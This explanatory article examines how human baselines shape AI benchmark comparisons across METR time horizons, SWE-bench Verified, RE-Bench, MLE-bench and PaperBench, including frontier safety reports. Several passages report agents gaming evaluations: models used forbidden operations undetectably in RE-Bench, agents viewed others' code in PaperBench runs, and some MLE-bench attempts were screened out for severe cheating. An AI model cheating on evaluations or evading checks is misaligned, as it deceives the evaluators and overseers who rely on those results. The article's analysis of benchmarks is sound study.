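Lack of context makes the measured times longer than an employee's would be, but Kwa and colleagues point out that their contractors' above-average skill has the opposite effect. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

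Suppose a contractor fixes a bug in an hour and an average engineer, equally new to the code, needs 90 minutes. If knowing the project makes that engineer five times as fast, they need 18 minutes, so the contractor's hour is far too long an estimate. If the task is self-contained and prior knowledge saves only 10% of the time, they need 81 minutes, and the contractor's hour is too short.

METR thinks the missing context matters more for experts. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. So an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an established professional's daily work.

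Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work as the target for their forecast partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. An AI system that could handle month-long tasks might therefore be able to pick up context on the job, as a person does. If so, the distinction between low-context and high-context work would matter less for such a system than for one with a horizon of a few hours.

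### What happened with SWE-bench Verified

The human experts' prior knowledge of a project can change how fast AI agents appear to improve, as well as how long their time horizons are. Kwa and colleagues encountered this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib.

SWE-bench Verified annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. Such an engineer has more context than a METR contractor and less than a maintainer. The annotators sorted the issues into four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

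The researchers assigned each issue a single time, the geometric mean of the ends of its range. An issue in the one-to-four-hour range counts as two hours, and one in the shortest range, under 15 minutes, counts as 3.9 minutes. They then had contractors attempt six of the issues. The four in the shortest range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the assumed 3.9. The two in the one-to-four-hour range averaged 131.6 minutes, only 10% above the assumed 120.

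This comparison covers only six issues, and it sets estimates against measured times instead of timing two groups of people. Still, the gap was large on quick fixes and almost disappeared on longer ones, as we would expect if the LessWrong reply is right.

Underestimating the human time for only the easy issues makes progress look too fast. Weak models solve mostly easy issues, so their horizons are too short, while those of stronger models change less. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, the figures were 39 and 51 minutes. The horizon therefore grew about sixfold between the two models on METR's tasks and more than sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified.

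Across the models in the comparison, horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks when the researchers used only 2024 models. They suspect the annotators' estimates explain at least part of the difference. Both figures describe progress up to the end of 2024, not the current pace.

### Newer studies of maintainers

METR has since collected far more data from people who know their projects well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 real issues in repositories the developers had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each issue, and developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

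The study supports the idea that context explains part of the gap between maintainers and AI. In the later part of the study, developers rated their experience with the type of task from 1 to 5 before starting each issue. AI slowed them down more on issues where they rated their experience highly, although Becker and colleagues call this only moderate evidence. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code to make a change.

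Even a long-standing maintainer can be new to part of the work, so years spent on a project are an imperfect measure of context for any particular issue. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) for the first time, and thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

The trial can't replace METR's four pairs because nobody gave the same issues to outsiders. It also provides little evidence about long tasks, since the researchers asked developers to split up anything they expected to take more than two hours.

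Maintainers' knowledge of their project also matters when they judge an agent's work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written ones, so METR divides every result by that figure, and a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

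Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's automatic score, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Test scores can therefore overstate how often an agent's work would satisfy someone who knows the project. The study, whose newest models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, did not measure how long that person would have taken to do the work.

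Measuring that time is getting harder. In February, METR (2026) reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The times for work without AI therefore exclude many of the tasks on which AI would help most.

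Developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. It lists several alternatives, including giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. A study could directly measure how the effect of knowing a project changes with task length by timing maintainers and equally skilled outsiders on the same fixed tasks, including some that take a day or more.

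## Reading a RE-Bench result, based on specialists given eight hours

For most of its tasks, METR gives contractors a target score and records how long they take to reach it. In RE-Bench, everyone instead has eight hours, and METR records the score. A RE-Bench comparison therefore shows who does better work in a given amount of time, and the winner can change if the time limit does.

### The seven tasks

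Kwa and colleagues list the seven original tasks, all machine learning engineering problems with a number to improve. For several tasks, that number depends on the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Task | What the person or agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speeds up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) a language model, without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the running time |
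| Optimize a Kernel | Writes a GPU program that computes running totals over 100 billion inputs | Logarithm of the running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repairs a language model with scrambled word representations | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predicts the best design for a large training run from much smaller ones | Loss achieved plus prediction error |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Builds a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) |
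| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turns GPT-2, an early language model, into a chatbot | Win rate against two other versions of GPT-2, with another model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Writes prompts and software to help GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in the language Rust | Percentage solved out of 175 |

The logarithms reward proportional improvement. Cutting a running time from 200 seconds to 100 earns as much as cutting it from 100 to 50.

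The Scaling Law Experiment is the closest of the seven to research. The aim is to design a model for a training run of 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A larger model uses more operations per training step, so it gets fewer steps, and the best size is somewhere between a tiny model trained for a long time and a huge one trained briefly. The person or agent can't find that size by testing models at the full budget, because their training runs must use less than 10¹⁶ operations, a fiftieth of the target. One approach is to train small models of several sizes, fit a curve to their losses and extend the curve to the larger budget.

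They then submit a model size, a number of training steps and a prediction of the loss. The score is the achieved loss plus the prediction error, and lower is better. A submission that predicts a loss of 3.2 and achieves 3.3 scores 3.3 + 0.1 = 3.4. One that predicts 3.0 and achieves 3.25 scores worse, at 3.25 + 0.25 = 3.5, despite its lower loss. Neither entrant sees a score while working, which matters for how evaluators combine repeated attempts.

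### The average specialist as the pass mark

The baseliners for RE-Bench came from the same pool as METR's other contractors and had the same incentives. But METR told them to get the highest score they could in eight hours and let them use AI tools. Nobody can fail under these rules, so METR has no failed attempts to drop.

A time horizon still needs a pass or a fail for every agent run. Kwa and colleagues set each task's success threshold at the mean score of the people who worked on it for between seven and nine hours. They also give each task a length of eight hours. (The appendix that describes these baselines refers to six tasks, while the main text counts seven.)

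Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes METR as collecting human completion times for all three of its task sets. For RE-Bench, though, the eight hours is a time limit METR chose. If specialists usually reached the average score after three hours and then got stuck, METR would still count the task as eight hours long. An agent that passed would get credit for an eight-hour task even though its work was no better than what a specialist could do in three. This could noticeably affect the horizons of strong models, because RE-Bench's seven tasks were half of the 14 tasks in METR's original suite that counted as eight hours or longer.

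An agent that passes has beaten the average result of specialists who spent eight hours on an unfamiliar problem and could use the AI tools available when RE-Bench came out in 2024 or earlier. Kwa and colleagues warn that these tools may have biased the human scores upwards. That concern applies when comparing agents with unaided people, but the pass mark is probably too low for comparing them with specialists who use current tools.

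Many specialists would miss the pass mark. If their scores were evenly spread, about half would fail, and one exceptional score could raise the mean, and so the pass mark, enough for most of them to fail. An agent that passes half the time on these tasks may therefore be about as good as the specialists, whereas on a task with a fixed target, a 50% success rate could be far below theirs.

Counting only runs of seven to nine hours leaves out people who stopped early. This makes the pass mark higher than the average for everyone who tried if those people gave up with poor scores, or lower if they stopped because they already had a good solution.

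### How the time budget changes the winner

The table below shows invented scores for one task, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a good solution written by a person.

| Total time | Specialist working continuously | Agent working continuously | Agent, best of several two-hour attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.37 (one attempt) |
| 8 hours | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.54 (four attempts) |
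| 32 hours | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 (sixteen attempts) |

The agent is well ahead after two hours, perhaps because it can read the code and write a first version in minutes while the specialist is still working out what the task involves. The specialist is ahead at eight hours and, by 32 hours, leads the continuously working agent by 0.30. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agent and people, finding that the agent beats experts if the test stops at two hours and that experts beat the agent if the test is a single long attempt.

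The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found this kind of reversal in results for agents from 2024 and 2025. On PaperBench, machine learning PhDs started behind OpenAI's o1 and later overtook it.

The last column of the table changes the result again. It assumes that a two-hour attempt by the agent has a 10% chance of scoring 1.0 and a 90% chance of scoring 0.3, which averages 0.37. The chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds is

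$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

so the expected best score is about 0.81 × 1.0 + 0.19 × 0.3 = 0.87. The agent now beats the specialist at 32 hours, although no single attempt has become any better.

METR scores each run separately when it converts results to passes and failures. With a pass mark of 0.60, METR would record this agent as succeeding on 10% of its two-hour attempts. The best of sixteen attempts would be above the pass mark 81% of the time.

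People can have repeated attempts too. Thirty-two hours of human work could mean four specialists working separately for eight hours each. Suppose half of all specialists score 0.2 in that time and half score 1.0, for the same average of 0.60. The best score among four specialists would then average 0.95, which puts the humans ahead again. So before accepting a comparison at equal total time, a reader should check whether both sides could divide that time into separate attempts.

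Keeping the agent's best attempt is fair when the best attempt is easy to identify. A company that wants a faster script can run sixteen copies of an agent at once, time the results and use the fastest. This takes two hours, and the main cost is computing. When only an expert can tell which attempt is best, the company has to pay for that judgement or accept something closer to the average attempt.

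Scoring a group of attempts by its best result also makes undetected cheating more of a problem. In the restricted-architecture task, Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used forbidden operations indirectly, in ways that automatic checks could not catch. They say this did not meaningfully affect their results. But if models cheated successfully in 5% of attempts and got very high scores, the success rate for individual attempts would rise by at most five percentage points, whereas 56% of groups of sixteen would contain at least one cheating attempt, which would probably set the group's score.

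### How Google DeepMind and Amazon used the tasks

Amazon has used RE-Bench to look for signs that its models could automate AI research. Its threshold for concern is a system that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports observations from some of the tasks, chosen because they offered clear signals about the model's ability to do research independently. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) also take a qualitative approach to RE-Bench in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. They conclude that the model remains within Amazon's safety thresholds, and METR reviewed the evaluation. Such observations can show how an agent goes wrong, but they are a poor basis for ranking it against specialists.

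Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses RE-Bench to check whether Gemini 3 Pro is approaching a critical capability level, the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. For automating machine learning research, that level is the ability to do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. An alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

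Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in its evaluation, leaving out the chatbot and Rust tasks because they need internet access. Those are the only two scored on a win rate or a share of problems solved, so its average covers only running times and losses and isn't comparable with an average over all seven.

Each agent had a total budget of 32 hours per task, split into sixteen attempts of two hours. Google DeepMind ran 24 attempts and repeatedly drew random samples of sixteen from them, keeping the highest score in each sample. A single exceptional run can have a lot of influence under this procedure. If the sampling allows repeats, as this technique normally does, any particular run appears in about half of the samples:

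$$1 - \left(\frac{23}{24}\right)^{16} \approx 0.49$$

For the Scaling Law Experiment, Google DeepMind used the average of the attempts instead of the best, because the agent can't see its scores on that task and so couldn't choose its best submission.

Google DeepMind took its human results from the original RE-Bench study instead of testing new people. It normalised every score against a human-written solution, so a score of 1 means matching that solution. METR's pass mark is instead the average of many timed attempts, which could be higher or lower than 1.

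Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) later put Gemini 3 Pro's overall score at 1.04, which means that on average it slightly beat the human-written solutions. Google DeepMind had described that score as "substantially below" the alert threshold.

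Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 in its Deep Think mode, which was also below the alert threshold. Some of the increase may come from using that mode. The threshold must be higher than 1.27, so "below the alert threshold" does not mean "below human level".

The same model card reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored double the human baseline on Optimize LLM Foundry. It cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human solution. "Double" is right if it means that the model's script runs twice as fast. But the task's score uses the logarithm of the running time. If the original script counts as 0 and the human solution as 1, the model's normalised score is

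$$\frac{\ln 300 - \ln 47}{\ln 300 - \ln 94} \approx 1.6$$

In seconds saved, the model did only 1.23 times as well as the person (253 compared with 206). All three figures come from the same two scripts.

A high score on one task can also account for much of an average. If Google DeepMind used the same five tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and this one contributed a score of 2, the other four averaged about 1.09. If it contributed 1.6, they averaged about 1.19. Either way, the model did better than the human solutions overall, but its average lead on the other four tasks was smaller than the headline average suggests.

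Once models passed the human standard, RE-Bench became less informative for METR's purposes than for Google's. When every run passes a task, METR's conversion gives the same result for a model that just beats the average specialist and one that does twice as well. Google's continuous score can still rise, as it did from 1.04 to 1.27, so it can show that models are improving.

The safety implications of that improvement are less clear. Google DeepMind argues that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This was a good argument when scores were low, but it doesn't apply to a model that beats the human solutions. Such a model might still be unable to do the rest of a researcher's job, and Cunningham and colleagues give some reason to think so, having found that models do well at optimisation but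 poorly at complex debugging. But reassurance would then require evidence about the rest of the job, or a good case for the current alert threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model card published in May, gives no new RE-Bench score. It relies on the Gemini 3.1 Pro results, on the grounds that the newer model has no materially greater capabilities relevant to severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026, so neither set of results is enough to support a claim about Google's latest models.

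## Reading an MLE-bench medal, based on past Kaggle competitors

The human baselines for METR's time horizons and RE-Bench came from recruited contractors. OpenAI's MLE-bench instead uses the final leaderboards of 75 Kaggle competitions, so its reference population is every team that chose to enter. Some of those teams competed more than ten years ago.

### From a Kaggle contest to an agent's rank

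In a Kaggle competition, the organisers publish a dataset and withhold some of the answers. Teams train a model on the part that includes answers, use it to predict the withheld ones, and upload their predictions. Kaggle ranks the teams on a metric set in advance. In one 2019 competition, teams predicted the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule, and first place paid $12,500. Prizes across the 75 competitions in MLE-bench totalled $1.95 million, according to Chan and colleagues.

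Many competitions let a team upload up to five entries a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The final ranking comes from a private leaderboard, which uses different withheld data. Chan and colleagues found that teams sometimes tuned their entries so closely to the public leaderboard that the entries did worse on other data, so MLE-bench uses the private leaderboard.

MLE-bench selected its tasks from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. It excluded those run by Kaggle's community, and the researchers screened the remaining 586 by hand for clear descriptions and metrics they could compute themselves. The paper acknowledges that AI research is often messier, because working out the problem, the data and the metric is part of the job.

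The agent gets the description and the data, trains a model, and submits a file of the model's predictions. The agent may not fill in answers from its own knowledge. MLE-bench scores the file and ranks the score against a copy of the leaderboard saved in 2024. The headline result is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour.

### Who is on the leaderboard

Each line of a Kaggle leaderboard belongs to a team of one or more people. The team may be professionals competing for the prize money or a student trying out a first model. The leaderboard doesn't show what the team knew beforehand or how many hours it worked.

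People who placed near the top of a large contest were probably very good at this kind of problem and worked hard on it. The median entrant might have submitted twice and lost interest. Beating the median is therefore weak evidence that an agent matches experts. A medal is better evidence, though how much better depends on the size of the contest.

### What a medal requires

MLE-bench copies Kaggle's medal thresholds, which change with the number of teams:

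| Size of contest | Bronze goes down to | Silver goes down to | Gold goes down to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 teams | 40% of the field | 20% of the field | 10% of the field |
| 100 to 249 teams | 40% of the field | 20% of the field | 10th place |
| 250 to 999 teams | 100th place | 50th place | 10th place, plus one place for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 teams or more | 10% of the field | 5% of the field | 10th place, plus one place for every 500 teams |

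Here is what those rules require in contests of four sizes:

| Teams | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Top 32 (40%) | Top 16 (20%) | Top 8 (10%) |
| 250 | Top 100 (40%) | Top 50 (20%) | Top 10 (4%) |
| 1,000 | Top 100 (10%) | Top 50 (5%) | Top 12 (1.2%) |
| 1,500 | Top 150 (10%) | Top 75 (5%) | Top 13 (0.9%) |

An agent whose score would have placed 90th gets a bronze medal in a competition with 1,500 teams, but no medal in one with 200 teams, where only the top 80 win medals.

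Chan and colleagues write that the thresholds vary so that a given medal "should always reflect a similar level of achievement across different competitions". Whether it does depends on who enters the larger contests. Contests with 250 and 1,000 teams both give medals to the top 100. If the extra 750 teams are all beginners who finish below everyone else, a bronze takes the same skill in both. But if the extra teams are as good as the first 250, about 400 of the 1,000 are good enough for a bronze in the smaller contest, and only 100 of them get one.

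The first case is plausible, since a popular contest probably attracts more casual entrants. The truth is likely between the two cases, which would make medals harder to win in large contests. Chan and colleagues don't test this, and a leaderboard alone doesn't contain enough information to do so.

The difference can greatly affect a medal rate. An agent that always finished exactly a quarter of the way down the leaderboard would win a medal in every contest with up to 400 teams but in no larger ones. Its medal rate would depend entirely on the sizes of the contests in the benchmark.

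MLE-bench also applies the medal thresholds to competitions for which Kaggle awarded no medals. Teams may have put less effort into those, which would make it easier to rank highly in them.

### Unequal conditions

The agents in the original experiments worked under very different conditions from the people they were ranked against:

| Condition | Kaggle teams | Agents | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
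| Time | Often weeks or months | 24 hours | People |
| Methods | Those known at the time of the contest | Those known when the model was trained | Agents |
| Hardware | A free 16 GB GPU from Kaggle, or their own machines | One 24 GB GPU and 440 GB of memory | Agents, compared with teams on older or free hardware |
| Feedback | Often up to five scored entries a day | Unlimited checks that the file is valid, but no scores | People |
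| Test data | The original test set | Usually a new test set taken from the old training data | Unclear |
| Winners' solutions | Unpublished during the contest | Possibly in the model's training data | Agents |

Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, using AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle contests. Its medal rate rose only from 8.7% to 11.8%. We can't infer how long human competitors worked from a contest's length, because a team that entered for three months may have worked on it for three weekends.

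Hardware made little difference to GPT-4o's medal rate. It won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. In the logs the researchers read, it never tried to use the second GPU. An agent that uses large models well would probably gain more from better hardware.

An agent can partly make up for the missing scores by setting aside some of its training data and testing itself on that, but this doesn't always work. During the 100-hour runs, GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one that it rated higher.

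Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a contest ends. In those cases, MLE-bench splits the public training data into new training and test sets, usually reserving 10% for the test. Agents therefore have less training data than the original teams had. In one audio competition, agents get two days of recordings to train on, while the original teams had four.

Some of the new test sets are also tiny. The Vesuvius Challenge, about reading ancient scrolls, originally had three training samples and two test samples. In MLE-bench, agents train on two of the original training samples and are tested on the third. With so little data, luck matters a lot, so a weak agent will sometimes win a medal and a strong agent will sometimes miss one.

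Chan and colleagues checked that the organisers' example entry scored similarly on the old and new test sets. They also confirmed that example and gold-standard entries gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. They expect scores to be comparable "especially on average", so there is more reason to trust a medal rate over 75 competitions than any single medal.

### Old contests and modern methods

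The agents' biggest advantage is probably the age of the contests. A team in 2013 could not download the pretrained models that are now routine, so it had to use weaker methods. Beating that team's score now takes less skill than it did then.

To account for this, the researchers rated each competition's complexity by estimating how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models. They rated 22 competitions low (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours). A sensible solution won't necessarily win a medal, but these estimates suggest that part of the benchmark is now fairly routine work.

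The models in the 2024 experiments won medals on competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled on later ones. The later contests were often harder, and the models had probably seen less discussion of them in training. Better methods among the later human competitors could also have contributed, but we can't tell how much from the dates alone.

The mix of medals also suggests that the agent benefits from the age of the contests. OpenAI's o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%. In a contest with 1,500 teams, gold covers 13 places and bronze covers 75, so a competitor who usually finishes near the medal positions should win more bronzes than golds. The agent tended to win either gold or no medal. We would expect this pattern if modern methods make some old contests easy, but memorised winning solutions could also produce it.

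### Checks for memorised solutions

After a contest, the winners often explain their approach on Kaggle's forum, and many teams publish their code. The researchers looked for signs that models were benefiting from this material in three ways:

- They compared the agents' code with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition, using a plagiarism detector. No medal-winning submission passed the 60% similarity threshold for review.
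- They measured how well GPT-4o's base model predicted the text of each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Greater familiarity did not go with higher scores.
- They rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the tasks came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten versions and 8.5% with the originals.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4o was not simply copying. But the third check is weaker than it sounds. The paper's example of a rewritten description keeps the original file and column names, including the unusual "scalar_coupling_constant", so a model that had read about the contest could still recognise it.

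None of the checks would reliably catch a model that borrowed a winner's general strategy and wrote its own code. The last two tested only GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues don't claim that the results will hold for later models. They mention that GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of data from a different Kaggle competition, about survivors of the *Titanic*.

Since then, developers have gained a more direct way to expose models to these tasks. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is an environment for training agents on Kaggle competitions, with 150 tasks for training and 50 for evaluation. It draws on 68 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. If all 68 are among those 200 tasks, at least 18 must be in the training set, because the evaluation set has room for only 50. A model trained on that set would have practised on part of MLE-bench. So when reading a recent result, it helps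 to know whether the developer trained the model on Kaggle competitions.

### Seven golds and the Grandmaster title

Chan and colleagues note that a person needs five gold medals to become a Kaggle Grandmaster, and that o1-preview averaged seven on MLE-bench. A reader could easily take this to mean that the model was better than a Grandmaster in 2024.

The paper gives three important caveats: Kaggle did not award medals in all of the chosen competitions, MLE-bench slightly changes the data and grading, and agents can often use newer technology than the original competitors had. A count of golds also depends on how many contests an agent enters, as well as how well it does in them. The agent attempted 75 contests in each run, and seven golds is a success rate of only 9.4%. GPT-4o won gold in 5% of attempts with the same scaffold, so it would average five golds on a benchmark of 100 contests.

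In about 70% of its attempts, o1-preview either failed to beat the median team or did not submit a valid file. About 60% of its medals came from the 22 low-complexity competitions. The 2024 experiment supports the claim that o1-preview could reach a gold-medal score on a few old contests. A better comparison would enter the agent in new contests alongside current Grandmasters and look at all of their results.

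The same paper says that winning a medal in every competition, the top of the scale, would be comparable to what the very best human competitors have achieved over years of effort. Only nine people had won medals in 75 or more competitions, partly because few people enter that many. The number therefore doesn't show how many people could win 75 medals if they attempted these tasks with today's tools.

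### From the median entry to most researchers

The second claim comes from *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a Baidu paper about a system that generates many candidate solutions and repeatedly improves the best ones. FM Agent beat the median human entry in 51.56% of tasks, won a medal in 43.56% and won gold in 22.67%. The paper calls the first figure "highly competitive" and suggests that the agent can exceed "the majority of human machine learning researchers in specific, complex task scenarios".

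The paper bases that last statement on the medal results, especially the gold rate, and not on the median result. The median result could not support it, because FM Agent failed to beat the leaderboard median in 48.44% of tasks. Even where it did beat the median, it might have lost to every researcher who entered.

Suppose 1,000 teams enter a contest. Teams of researchers take the top 300 places, and 700 casual teams take the rest. An agent whose score would rank 400th beats about 60% of the field but none of the researchers. An agent must rank in the top 12 to earn a gold medal, so an agent with one beats nearly all of the researchers.

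The gold rate is therefore much better evidence. FM Agent reached gold-medal scores on about 17 of the 75 tasks, doing better than almost everyone who entered those competitions, including any researchers. But most machine learning researchers didn't enter, and those who did lacked the agent's newer methods. The overall gold rate also includes low-complexity competitions, so it can't by itself support a claim about complex tasks. A more accurate sentence would be "FM Agent reached gold-medal scores in about 23% of 75 past Kaggle competitions".

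A claim such as "better than half of Kaggle competitors" is incomplete without a list of the contests, because the choice of contests can change the result dramatically. Weco AI reported that its agent, AIDE, beat more than half of human competitors on a set of Kaggle data science contests. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available when Weco AI announced this would have beaten the median only about 10% of the time on MLE-bench, and they concluded that their selection of contests is harder.

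### Results in 2026

Medal rates have risen far above o1-preview's 16.9%. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called PRAXIST and reports the highest 2026 medal rate cited here for all 75 competitions. It also tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same tasks. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a third-party register of results, lists a slightly lower score for Disarray, which combines several companies' models.

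Because a full run is expensive, many researchers use MLE-bench Lite, which contains only the 22 low-complexity competitions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to test OpenAI's Codex and their own system, AiScientist, in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*.

| System | Reported by | Medals, all 75 | Medals, Lite (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAXIST with deepseek-v4-pro | Li and colleagues | 80.0% | 90.9% |
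| Disarray | Steel.dev | 77.8% | 90.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Li and colleagues | 73.3% | 81.8% |
| AiScientist with Gemini-3-Flash or GLM-5 | Chen and colleagues | Not reported | 81.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Chen and colleagues | Not reported | 68.2% |

On MLE-bench Lite, PRAXIST scored 90.9% and AiScientist 81.8%. PRAXIST's headline figure of 80.0% is for the full set, so it isn't directly comparable with AiScientist's Lite score. Claude Code also scored 81.8% on Lite, but 73.3% on the full set. On the 15 high-complexity competitions, Claude Code won medals in 53.3% and PRAXIST in 60.0%.

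The rows don't compare models fairly either, because the test conditions differed. In the MLE-bench repository, Chan and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs and reporting the average with its standard error. The AiScientist and Codex results follow that convention, with one GPU and 24 hours per task. PRAXIST and Claude Code each attempted the 75 tasks once, on more powerful GPUs, with up to eight experiments running at a time and a 36-hour limit on five of the tasks. The PRAXIST paper declines to compare its results with the public MLE-bench leaderboard.

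For each task, PRAXIST's figure also uses the highest-scoring official attempt that passed an integrity check. Keeping the best of many attempts raises the medal rate. In the 2024 experiments, o1-preview's rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition and needed a medal on only one of those attempts.

Claude Code's figure, by contrast, may be too low. Five of its tasks have no accepted score after a screen for severe cheating, and the paper counts them as failures. Without them, Claude Code won 55 medals in 70 tasks, or 78.6%, which is close to PRAXIST's rate. PRAXIST's 6.7-point lead therefore depends heavily on how the paper treats those five tasks, though leaving them out isn't clearly fairer, since an agent shouldn't benefit from having its suspicious results removed.

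Of PRAXIST's 60 medals, 49 were gold, ten silver and one bronze, an even stronger skew toward gold than o1-preview's. Once an agent clears the gold threshold on most tasks, the old leaderboards can measure little further improvement. They also can't show how far current human competitors would have moved the thresholds with the same modern tools.

*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest medal rate, 85.7%, but on the fewest tasks, with six medals in seven competitions. Xin, Siow and colleagues picked the seven from Lite to cover a range of difficulty and ran each once. The best earlier systems won five medals on the same seven, one fewer than EurekAgent.

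EurekAgent also worked under easier rules. It received official scores while it was still improving its solutions, whereas the original setup only checked that a file was valid. It could search the web, including for open-source solutions, although the original rules forbid agents from viewing other people's solutions online. The Kaggle teams had scores from the public leaderboard but no winners' solutions to look up.

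## Reading a PaperBench comparison, based on the best of three PhD attempts

PaperBench's human baseline comes from eight people, while a Kaggle leaderboard can contain more than a thousand teams. The headline human score is the average of only three of their attempts, one for each of three papers. That average was 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1, and later work still cites 41.4% as the human score.

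### Rebuilding a paper and scoring the attempt

PaperBench uses 20 papers that ICML, a major machine learning conference, selected for talks or spotlights in 2024. The agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code needed to repeat the experiments. It may search the web but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues found that agents broke this rule in 10 of 646 runs, and scored those runs as zero.

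The agent has to include a script that runs everything. The evaluators copy its work to a fresh machine and run the script there, which makes it harder for an agent to get credit for results it typed in. A language model then grades the work against a rubric that the agent never sees. OpenAI's engineers wrote the rubric with one of the paper's authors.

Each rubric breaks the paper down into small pass-or-fail requirements of three types:

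- **Code development:** the code appears to implement something correctly.
- **Execution:** a particular step ran when the evaluators ran the script.
- **Result match:** the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

For example, one paper on reinforcement learning has 437 requirements, of which 306 are about code, 124 are about execution and 7 are about results. One requirement is that the code sorts rewards into 32 bins the way the paper describes.

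The rubric is a tree, and each part of it has a weight for its importance. The score of any part is the weighted average of the parts below it:

$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The score at the top of the tree is the replication score. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 3 to implementing a method and 1 to an experiment that uses it. An agent meets 80% of the requirements for the method, all of which are about code. It also writes correct code for the experiment, but the script crashes before reaching it, so the agent meets one of the experiment's three equally weighted requirements. Its replication score is

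$$\frac{3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{4} \approx 68\%$$

even though it reproduced none of the paper's results.

The PhDs' scores were similarly uneven. Their best attempts scored 72.4% on code development, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on matching results. Their overall score of 41.4% therefore doesn't mean they reproduced 41% of the findings.

### Eight people and twelve attempts

The eight participants had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs from Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, Cornell, Purdue, TU Wien or UMass Amherst. Starace and colleagues screened their CVs, then tested them on machine learning and Git, which tracks changes to code. Participants were assigned to the papers they felt most confident about replicating. This probably raised their scores compared with random assignment, though nobody measured the difference.

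The researchers collected three independent attempts at each of four papers. Eight people made these twelve attempts, so some made more than one. They worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, the researchers graded the attempts and let only the best one on each paper continue. On one paper, that attempt ended after 24 hours of work, so the 48-hour result covers only the other three.

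Three of the conditions affect how to read the result:

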